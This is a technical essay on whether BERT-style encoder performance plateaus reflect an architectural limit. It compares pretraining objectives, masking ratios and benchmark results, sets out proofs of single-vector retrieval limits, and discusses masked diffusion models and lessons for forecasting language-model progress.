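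Dervishi and colleagues respond to the ELECTRA result with evidence from sentence embeddings. ELECTRA scores only 49.0 on MTEB after fine-tuning and 22.4 when frozen, with nothing on retrieval. In their view, a flat encoder trained with either objective does not learn features that work for both classification and embeddings, and a GLUE probe alone would not reveal the problem.

The reply is a good argument for using CrossBERT when one frozen encoder has to serve many purposes. But it does not explain why BERT's GLUE probe score fell as the model grew, because retuned ELECTRA has the same flat design and did well on that probe. The cause is more likely a combination of masked language modelling, the flat design and training settings than the design alone. Training CrossBERT's two-part network with replaced-token detection would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the design.

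### Detecting replaced tokens

Replaced-token detection avoids two of the suspected weaknesses of masked language modelling, because it puts no mask symbols in the encoder's input and gives a training signal at every token. DeBERTaV3, released in 2021, combines this objective with attention that handles a word's content and position separately.

The large DeBERTaV3 has a published GLUE average of 91.4, higher than later masked encoders that trained on far more text. Much of its advantage comes from one task:

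| Encoder | GLUE | CoLA | Mean of the other seven tasks | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, large | 91.4 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 91.9 |
| UltraBERT, 380 million | 91.0 | 71.2 | 93.8 | 91.3 |
| Ettin, 395 million | 90.8 | 71.3 | 93.6 | 91.3 |
| ModernBERT, 395 million | 90.5 | 71.4 | 93.2 | 90.8 |

Judging grammaticality, as CoLA requires, resembles spotting words that do not belong in their context. Park and colleagues showed how strongly the objective affects this task by training an encoder, already trained at 50% masking, on another 100 billion tokens with replaced-token detection. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its mean score on the other seven tasks increased only from 91.2 to 91.7.

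Without CoLA, DeBERTaV3 is level with Ettin and slightly behind UltraBERT. It leads by 0.6 points on MNLI, the most precise of the GLUE tasks, so it may be a little better at natural language inference.

UltraBERT scores higher on a wider set of tests. Park and colleagues averaged results from GLUE, SQuAD 2.0, two named-entity recognition tasks and a test of choosing the better chatbot answer. DeBERTaV3 averaged 74.2 at base size and 78.1 at large size, compared with 75.4 and 78.5 for the two UltraBERT models. The gap was much larger on search, where DeBERTaV3 scored 20.7 and 25.8 and UltraBERT scored 45.3 and 48.7.

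Park and colleagues also compared masked language modelling with replaced-token detection in 150-million-parameter encoders, altering the same share of tokens for each. With CoLA excluded, replaced-token detection had its largest advantage when about 15% of tokens were altered, the ratio that ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 used. The advantage shrank towards 3%, where so few tokens change that the kind of change hardly matters, and towards 50%, where the small model that chooses the substitutes has too little context to make them convincing. They conclude that encoders trained with masked language modelling at a low ratio can classify about as well without the damage to search performance.

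### Two designs on the same French text

Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, compared three kinds of encoder trained on the same French corpus of 275 billion tokens:

| Task | RoBERTa type | ModernBERT type | DeBERTaV3 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 92.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Question answering (F1) | 80.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Inference | 81.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Paraphrase | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
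| Product reviews | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.6 |

The DeBERTaV3 model did best on every task after one pass over the corpus, while the ModernBERT model had trained on a trillion tokens, more than three passes. ModernBERT's whole run still took fewer GPU-hours, 1,300 compared with 2,700 for DeBERTaV3, partly because the DeBERTaV3 software lacked some recent optimisations.

The comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the objective, because the DeBERTaV3 type also has different attention and the ModernBERT type used 30% masking, a ratio that lowered classification scores in Park and colleagues' experiments. ELECTRA and BERT in the CrossBERT study differ mainly in the objective, so they allow a closer comparison. After fine-tuning, ELECTRA led by 2.2 points on MNLI and 3.3 on QNLI, so the objective probably accounts for a good part of the French result. However, those encoders had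 trained on only 50 billion tokens, and the gap might shrink with longer training.

Antoun and colleagues also trained a ModernBERT on a filtered French corpus with more than three times as many unique tokens. This model reached its final performance sooner, but finished within half a point of the first ModernBERT on all five tasks. The researchers suggest that either the encoders had little room left to improve or the French benchmarks had little room left to show improvement.

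### Starting with next-token prediction

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues first trained 610-million-parameter models as decoders, to predict the next token, then turned them into encoders by switching to masked language modelling with attention in both directions. They compared models trained on roughly 30, 50 and 100 billion tokens in total. Models that spent the first quarter of training on next-token prediction had better fine-tuned scores than models trained only with masking. Those that spent three quarters of training on it did about as well as the masking-only models.

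Next-token prediction seems to help by speeding up early learning. It supplies a training signal at nearly every position, and models trained this way led on most tasks early on. They improved more slowly later, and masked encoders generally caught up with or overtook them on classification and question answering.

In a second experiment, the team took finished models that had each trained on 100 billion tokens and trained them on about 50 billion more with masking. The model that had started with next-token prediction outperformed the one that had used masking throughout. The advantage was therefore not limited to a single short run, but both models trained on far fewer than the trillions of tokens at which Park and colleagues' encoders levelled off. As with the early studies of masking, a method that learns faster on 100 billion tokens may have no advantage after 2 trillion. The 40% masking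 ratio may also have held back the purely masked encoders on classification.

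## Does a plateau show that the architecture has reached its limit?

A plateau does not by itself show that an encoder's architecture has reached its limit, because it reflects only one way of training one network, measured on one test. In the best-documented case, the 8.8-trillion-token runs, the same network scores higher with a different masking ratio. Researchers have proved one limit, which applies when a search system stores each document as a single vector, but trained encoders usually perform well below it.

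Using an encoder plateau to forecast the progress of language models in general also requires assuming that whatever holds encoders back holds decoders back too. A forecast made on that assumption in mid-2022 would have been badly wrong.

### The argument in steps

The case for an architectural ceiling goes like this:

1. Scores stopped rising as an input, such as training tokens, grew.
2. The test could have shown a rise.
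3. The added input was real, and training was sound.
4. No other way of training the same network does better.
5. So the architecture sets the limit.

Park and colleagues come close to concluding that the architecture has reached its limit when they write that encoders have "an upper bound on downstream performance that additional pre-training tokens cannot raise". But in the next sentence they ask how to raise that bound, and they spend the rest of the paper on that question. Their bound is the level at which more tokens stop helping under a given recipe. Hong and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2022, which they later dropped, that BERT-based architectures as such have a bound.

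### Did the scores stop rising?

For training tokens, yes. Two encoders of very different sizes gained nothing measurable on GLUE or SQuAD 2.0 between 2 and 8.8 trillion tokens.

The answer depends on what "architecture" means. Scores that stop rising with more training text are the right kind of evidence that a network with a fixed number of weights has reached its limit. Showing that the transformer encoder as a design has reached its limit would also require scores to stop rising with model size, and nobody has found the point where they do. XLM-R was still improving slightly at 10.7 billion parameters, and Park and colleagues' largest encoder beat their smallest by about 3 points on GLUE. They gave all their encoders 24 layers and increased only the width, so their results don't show how a deeper network would perform.

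### Could the test have shown a rise?

A plateau could show that the 150-million-parameter encoder has reached its limit, since the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder scored higher on the same items. The larger encoder can't be checked this way because nobody has trained an even larger one with the same recipe.

The way Park and colleagues chose fine-tuning settings may also have hidden a small gain. On the four large GLUE tasks, they tried 18 combinations of settings and reported the best score on the same development data they used to choose it. Picking the best of many runs raises every score slightly, and raises it more when the runs vary more, so the less-trained encoders would have benefited more if their runs varied more. This effect, like the noise in GLUE itself, could hide a gain of a few tenths of a point, but hardly one of two points.

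### Was the input real and the training sound?

Earlier claims about limits on size were wrong in this case. Researchers had found that BERT got worse when they widened it, but the Megatron-LM team trained the wider model successfully after moving the layer normalisation and changing other settings.

The long runs are much stronger evidence of a limit. The loss kept falling throughout, so training had not broken down, and the plateau began before the encoders had repeated much text. However, Park and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, for every size and training length in these experiments, whereas Dervishi and colleagues note that the best settings change with the compute budget. The larger encoder's long run took almost nine times as much compute as the smaller one's, so one rate is unlikely to have been ideal for both. This probably had little effect, because many combinations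 of settings work about equally well.

ScholarBERT is a weaker case. Hong and colleagues say they trained every model past convergence, but their runs were much shorter than RoBERTa's longest run, which was still improving on SQuAD 2.0 when it ended.

### Does another way of training do better?

The plateau in the long runs doesn't show that the architecture has reached its limit. Those runs used 30% masking, but the same 150-million-parameter network scores higher on GLUE with 6% masking and higher on BEIR with 50%. Similarly, a large ELECTRA model's frozen features looked poor until new training settings improved them.

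Similar results from different projects are better evidence that the architecture has reached its limit than any single run. Among encoders of roughly 300 to 400 million parameters, DeBERTaV3, ModernBERT, Ettin and UltraBERT all score within about a point of one another on GLUE, although their developers used different text and two different pretraining objectives. If only the training recipe limited scores, one would expect them to vary more.

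Encoders with similar GLUE scores differ more on tests that leave more room for improvement. On RAR-b's code problems, ModernBERT scores 34.0, Ettin 38.5 and UltraBERT 47.0. The similar GLUE scores are therefore probably due to the benchmark's wrong labels and shortage of hard items, which would bring good encoders' scores together whatever their potential.

### Why a bound under one recipe is weaker

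Write s(w) for the test score of a network with weights w. The ceiling of the architecture is the best score that any setting of the weights could give:

S* = max over all w of s(w)

A recipe r, meaning a choice of text, objective, settings and fine-tuning, ends at particular weights w_r(n) after n training tokens. If its score levels off at P_r, then

P_r ≤ S*

because the recipe found only some of the possible weights. A plateau is thus a lower bound on the ceiling: it shows that the architecture can do at least this well. A claim about the ceiling needs the opposite inequality, which has to hold for every setting of the weights, including all those that no training run has ever reached.

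If many good teams try to find a better recipe and none succeeds, a nearby ceiling becomes more likely. But even if every practical recipe failed, the architecture might not be the cause. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example. It constructs an artificial search task in which the right documents depend on whether hidden combinations of keywords contain an odd or even number of the words in the query, so changing one word can change the whole answer.

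A small network can solve this task perfectly. But Wikum and colleagues proved that a learner with access only to averages over the training examples needs exponentially many of those averages to do better than guessing. Ordinary gradient training counts as such a learner under certain conditions on batch size and numerical precision. All the usual training recipes would level off near chance on this task. Nobody has shown that real language tasks have this structure, so the example does not explain the encoder plateau. It shows only that performance can plateau before the architecture reaches its limit.

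### A limit that holds for every setting of the weights

Weller and colleagues proved the kind of result needed to show a real ceiling. It applies to search systems that turn each document and each query into one vector of d numbers, score each document by the inner product of its vector with the query's, and return the k highest-scoring documents.

Suppose there are n documents and a user might want any set of k of them. Suppose also that each wanted document must outscore each unwanted one by at least 2γ, where γ is called the margin and all vectors have length 1. Then

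d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The proof is short:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Some document i is in S but not T, and some document j is in T but not S.
2. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T does the reverse. Adding the two inequalities shows that the inner product of u_S − u_T with v_i − v_j is at least 4γ, where v_i and v_j are the document vectors.
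3. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. Comparing volumes, at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such balls fit, so there can be no more sets than that.

The proof holds for every possible set of weights, regardless of the training text, the objective, the number of layers or the quality of the encoder, so it sets a limit on the architecture. The only ways around this limit are to lengthen the vectors, accept a smaller margin or some mistakes, or stop using a single vector.

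### How tight the proved limit is

With a margin of 0.1, returning any set of 10 documents from a collection of a million requires at least 52 numbers per vector. BERT-Base's vectors have 768, well above this minimum. Weller and colleagues' table also lists much higher minimums, such as 3,296 numbers per vector for returning any set of 1,000 documents from a collection of the same size.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) qualifies those figures by showing that the best possible margin, with vectors of any length, is about 1/(2√k) when k is small compared with the number of documents, n. For sets of 1,000 that is 0.016, so no vectors could achieve a margin of 0.1. The paper's main result is more encouraging for search engines. A length proportional to k × log n is enough to get close to the best possible margin, so the length needed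 grows very slowly with the size of the collection.

Bangachev and colleagues cite older theorems that give the exact vector length needed when any margin, however small, is acceptable. A length of 2k + 1 is enough to separate any k wanted documents from the rest, and it is also necessary for collections of at least 3k + 1 documents. This assumes that wanted documents must score above zero and the rest below. If each query can have its own cut-off, the required length falls to 2k. For BERT-Base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, this means that any collection of 1,156 or more documents contains some set of 385 that no query vector can rank above all the others, regardless of how much pretraining the model has had.

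Real systems fail long before they reach this limit. Weller and colleagues' LIMIT dataset has short documents listing what people like and queries such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. In the small version, the queries cover nearly all pairs of 46 documents:

| Vectors for the 46-document version of LIMIT | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|
| Sufficient in theory, with a tiny margin | 5 |
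| Sufficient when gradient descent adjusts the vectors directly to the answers | 12 |
| Largest embedding models tested, which still fail | 4,096 |

The best of these models placed fewer than 60% of the right documents in the top two. Because no encoder has to compute the vectors in the middle row from text, Weller and colleagues treat them as a best case. But Bangachev and colleagues got perfect separation with much shorter vectors by changing the loss function, so the supposed best case depended partly on the training method.

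Wikum and colleagues made the same comparison on realistic collections. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched directly for the vector that would best pick out the right documents for each query. Using document vectors from DistilBERT, a small BERT-style encoder, they could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets. The clear exception was a collection of Covid papers, where the typical query has 529 right answers. That is more than half of the 768 numbers in each DistilBERT vector, so this collection may be close to the proved limit.

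Trained encoders rarely found more than 50% of the right documents. On a set of reasoning questions, fine-tuned DistilBERT found 96% of the right documents for its training queries but only 15% for new ones. The comparison with ideal vectors overstates what better training could achieve, because those vectors were chosen with knowledge of the answers, while an encoder has to work out its vectors from the query. Wikum and colleagues also trained only a small number of added weights. Still, the length of the vectors was clearly not what limited the encoders.

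The limit comes from representing each text as a single vector, not from two-way attention, so changing the output of a BERT-style network can remove it. GTE-ModernColBERT, built on ModernBERT, stores a vector for every token and matches query words to document words. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, it found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries, while a single-vector model with 4 billion parameters found 6.8%.

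### Two-way networks that generate text

If two-way attention or masked language modelling put a low limit on performance, networks that use them should also do badly at other tasks, such as generating text. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) tested this with DeBERTa, an encoder pretrained by masked language modelling. Samuel generated text without further training by adding mask symbols after a prompt, having the model fill in the first one, and repeating.

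The table compares the largest DeBERTa with a GPT-3 decoder of similar size. Each model got one solved example before each question.

| Average score | GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | DeBERTa, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 57.8 | 68.4 |
| Completing texts and resolving pronouns | 65.9 | 72.8 |
| Translation | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Factual and commonsense questions | 36.3 | 33.3 |

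On SuperGLUE, DeBERTa nearly matched the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 68.9. Across four sizes of DeBERTa, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, scores rose about as steadily as GPT-3's, and they rose faster on SuperGLUE.

DeBERTa had some advantages in this comparison. It processed about 1 trillion training tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used 3.3 times as much compute. But its corpus was much smaller and contained little foreign-language text, which probably explains part of its poor performance at translation.

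DeBERTa's weakness on facts may be more telling. It correctly answered 14.3% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA, while GPT-3 answered 26.5%. Samuel suggests that a masked model can often find a fact in the surrounding text during training, so it has less need to store it. If so, the weakness would come from the training objective, and GLUE scores would barely reflect it.

Masked diffusion models take the idea much further. LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues released in 2025, is a network with two-way attention and 8 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch, as *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) notes, on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its training resembles BERT's but differs in the share of tokens hidden. *Forget BIT, It Is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives the loss, which in the notation used for BERT is

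L = −E[(1/τ) Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̃)]

For each passage, the training program draws the masking ratio τ at random between 0 and 1, whereas BERT always masks 15%. Dividing each passage's loss by τ stops heavily masked passages from dominating the total just because they contain more predictions. With this weighting, the loss is a bound on how improbable the whole text is under the model, so lowering it trains the model to generate text.

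The wide range of masking ratios matters because LLaDA starts generating text from a sequence made up entirely of mask symbols. It predicts every token, masks the predictions it is least confident about, and repeats until no masks remain (*Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). BERT's training never includes passages that are almost entirely masked.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, describe the original LLaDA as competitive with decoders of similar size, but say that diffusion models trained from scratch still lag behind the best decoders, which they attribute to less training data and less mature software. They built their own models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters, by continuing to train finished decoders on masked text. During this training they gradually enlarged the block within which tokens can attend in both directions, from one token to 4,096,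 then shrank it again so that the models would run faster.

| Average over a broad set of benchmarks | Diffusion model | Decoder it came from | Qwen3 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 16 billion parameters | 64.3 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| Larger model, 100 billion parameters | 73.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

The Qwen3 decoders have 8 and 30 billion parameters respectively.

These results are weak evidence of what masked training can achieve, because the models inherited much of their knowledge from decoders. They are better evidence about the architecture's limit, which depends only on what the best possible weights can do, however they are found. A network that fills in masked tokens with two-way attention can evidently hold the abilities of a strong chatbot. However, the finished models attend in both directions only within short blocks and write the blocks from left to right, so they are partly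 decoders.

None of this shows that a 150-million-parameter encoder can score higher on GLUE. But it makes two-way attention an unlikely explanation for the plateau.

### From encoders to language models in general

A forecaster who applies an encoder plateau to all language models must also assume that what limits encoders limits decoders. This assumption has some support, since both are transformers that learn from similar text, both follow power laws in pretraining loss, and some small decoders have levelled off too.

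Whether decoders will plateau as encoders did depends on what caused the encoders' plateau. A shortage of capacity in a network of fixed size would affect decoders too, but their developers also make them larger. A saturated benchmark is a problem only for those who rely on it. A poor masking ratio would not affect decoders, because next-token prediction has no masking ratio. If there were nothing more to learn from text, every language model would be affected, but then the encoders' loss should have stopped falling, and it did not. Since nobody knows which cause matters most, the encoders' plateau gives little reason to expect one in decoders.

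Extrapolating from levelling curves can also mislead, as an early forecast shows. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019), van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, on up to 80 million words. They tested whether the networks assigned a higher probability to the right verb or pronoun in sentences such as "The author that the guards like laughs". Beyond a certain size, larger networks barely helped, and each increase in text helped less than the one before. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that matching human accuracy would take an unrealistically large corpus. They also found that BERT and the first GPT did worse than the LSTMs on some constructions, and called for architectures that need less data.

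The curves were a sound description of LSTMs, and nobody has shown that those networks would have needed less text than estimated. But they were a misleading guide to the future of language models, because developers soon switched almost entirely to transformers and trained them on corpora that would have seemed unrealistic in 2019. Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa-type encoders needed only 100 million words to exceed human accuracy on one kind of agreement. With 30 billion words, RoBERTa came within about 3 points of human accuracy across a wide range of grammar. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose.

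Part of the 2019 argument still holds. Adding text is an inefficient way to improve a model's grammar, and RoBERTa still scored far below people on sentences with quantifiers.

### A forecast from mid-2022

In June 2022, the evidence on whether encoders had reached their limit was mixed. Hong and colleagues had just compared 14 encoders on 11 scientific tasks, expecting larger models trained on more text to perform best, and reported that the results contradicted this. Gains had also shrunk with scale for RoBERTa and Megatron-LM. But METRO-LM had recently set records with 5.4 billion parameters, and PubMedBERT beat ScholarBERT in the ScholarBERT paper's own tables.

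The most cautious forecast from this evidence was that encoders of BERT-Large's size would not get much better at finding names. A rough test is to compare Park and colleagues' scores for RoBERTa-Large and UltraBERT, which are similar in size and were both trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

| Test | RoBERTa, 355 million (2019) | UltraBERT, 380 million (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names (Few-NERD) | 68.1 | 68.3 |
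| Finding names (MultiCoNER v2) | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| GLUE | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| BEIR | 42.8 | 47.7 |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 68.5 | 78.8 |
| Finding code solutions (RAR-b) | 20.3 | 47.0 |
| Search in long documents (LongEmbed) | 32.2 | 74.9 |

The cautious forecast was fairly accurate. Seven years of work added 0.2 points on Few-NERD, which has 66 entity types, and 1.2 points on MultiCoNER v2. Both datasets use general text, so the forecast for scientific text remains untested.

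A broader forecast, that encoders had reached their limit, did badly. With UltraBERT, the score on code search more than doubled at nearly the same model size and number of training tokens. UltraBERT had a much larger corpus that included code and mathematics, a larger encoder to imitate, some changes to the network and the ability to process longer texts. Nobody knows how much each contributed, but ScholarBERT's experiments held most of these factors fixed. Two of the tests with the largest gains, RewardBench and RAR-b, did not exist in 2022, so a forecaster could not have known how much room for improvement they would show.

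A mid-2022 forecast of little further progress on fine-tuned benchmarks would have been right for GLUE. DeBERTaV3 had already scored 91.4, and UltraBERT scores 91.0. The better reason for that forecast was that encoders already scored above the human average, so the benchmark left little room to improve. SQuAD 2.0 left just as little. In Bie and colleagues' tests, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 decoder scores 89.5 on it without fine-tuning on the task, about the human score and slightly below UltraBERT's.

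The forecast for AI in general, that language models were close to their limit, was wrong by a wide margin. In March 2022, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on the MMLU exam. By the end of 2025, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 decoder scored 80.9%. Bie and colleagues' larger model solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, AIME, and 94.5% of a standard set of programming exercises. The encoder studies had measured none of these abilities. Their results were compatible with almost any future for decoders, so they should have changed the forecast very little.

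Looking only at decoders could lead a forecaster to the opposite mistake of concluding that encoders have no limit. Chinchilla's scaling law, new in mid-2022, suggested that more tokens would always lower the loss of a model of fixed size, though by less and less. That forecast was right about encoders' loss, but more than three quarters of the compute in Park and colleagues' long runs brought no measurable gain on their tasks. A decoder's loss curve also would not have revealed the limit on single vectors. The same theorem applies to BERT and to a decoder turned into an embedding model. With vectors of 2,560 numbers, such as those of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, some sets of 1,281 documents cannot be retrieved together however long the model trains.
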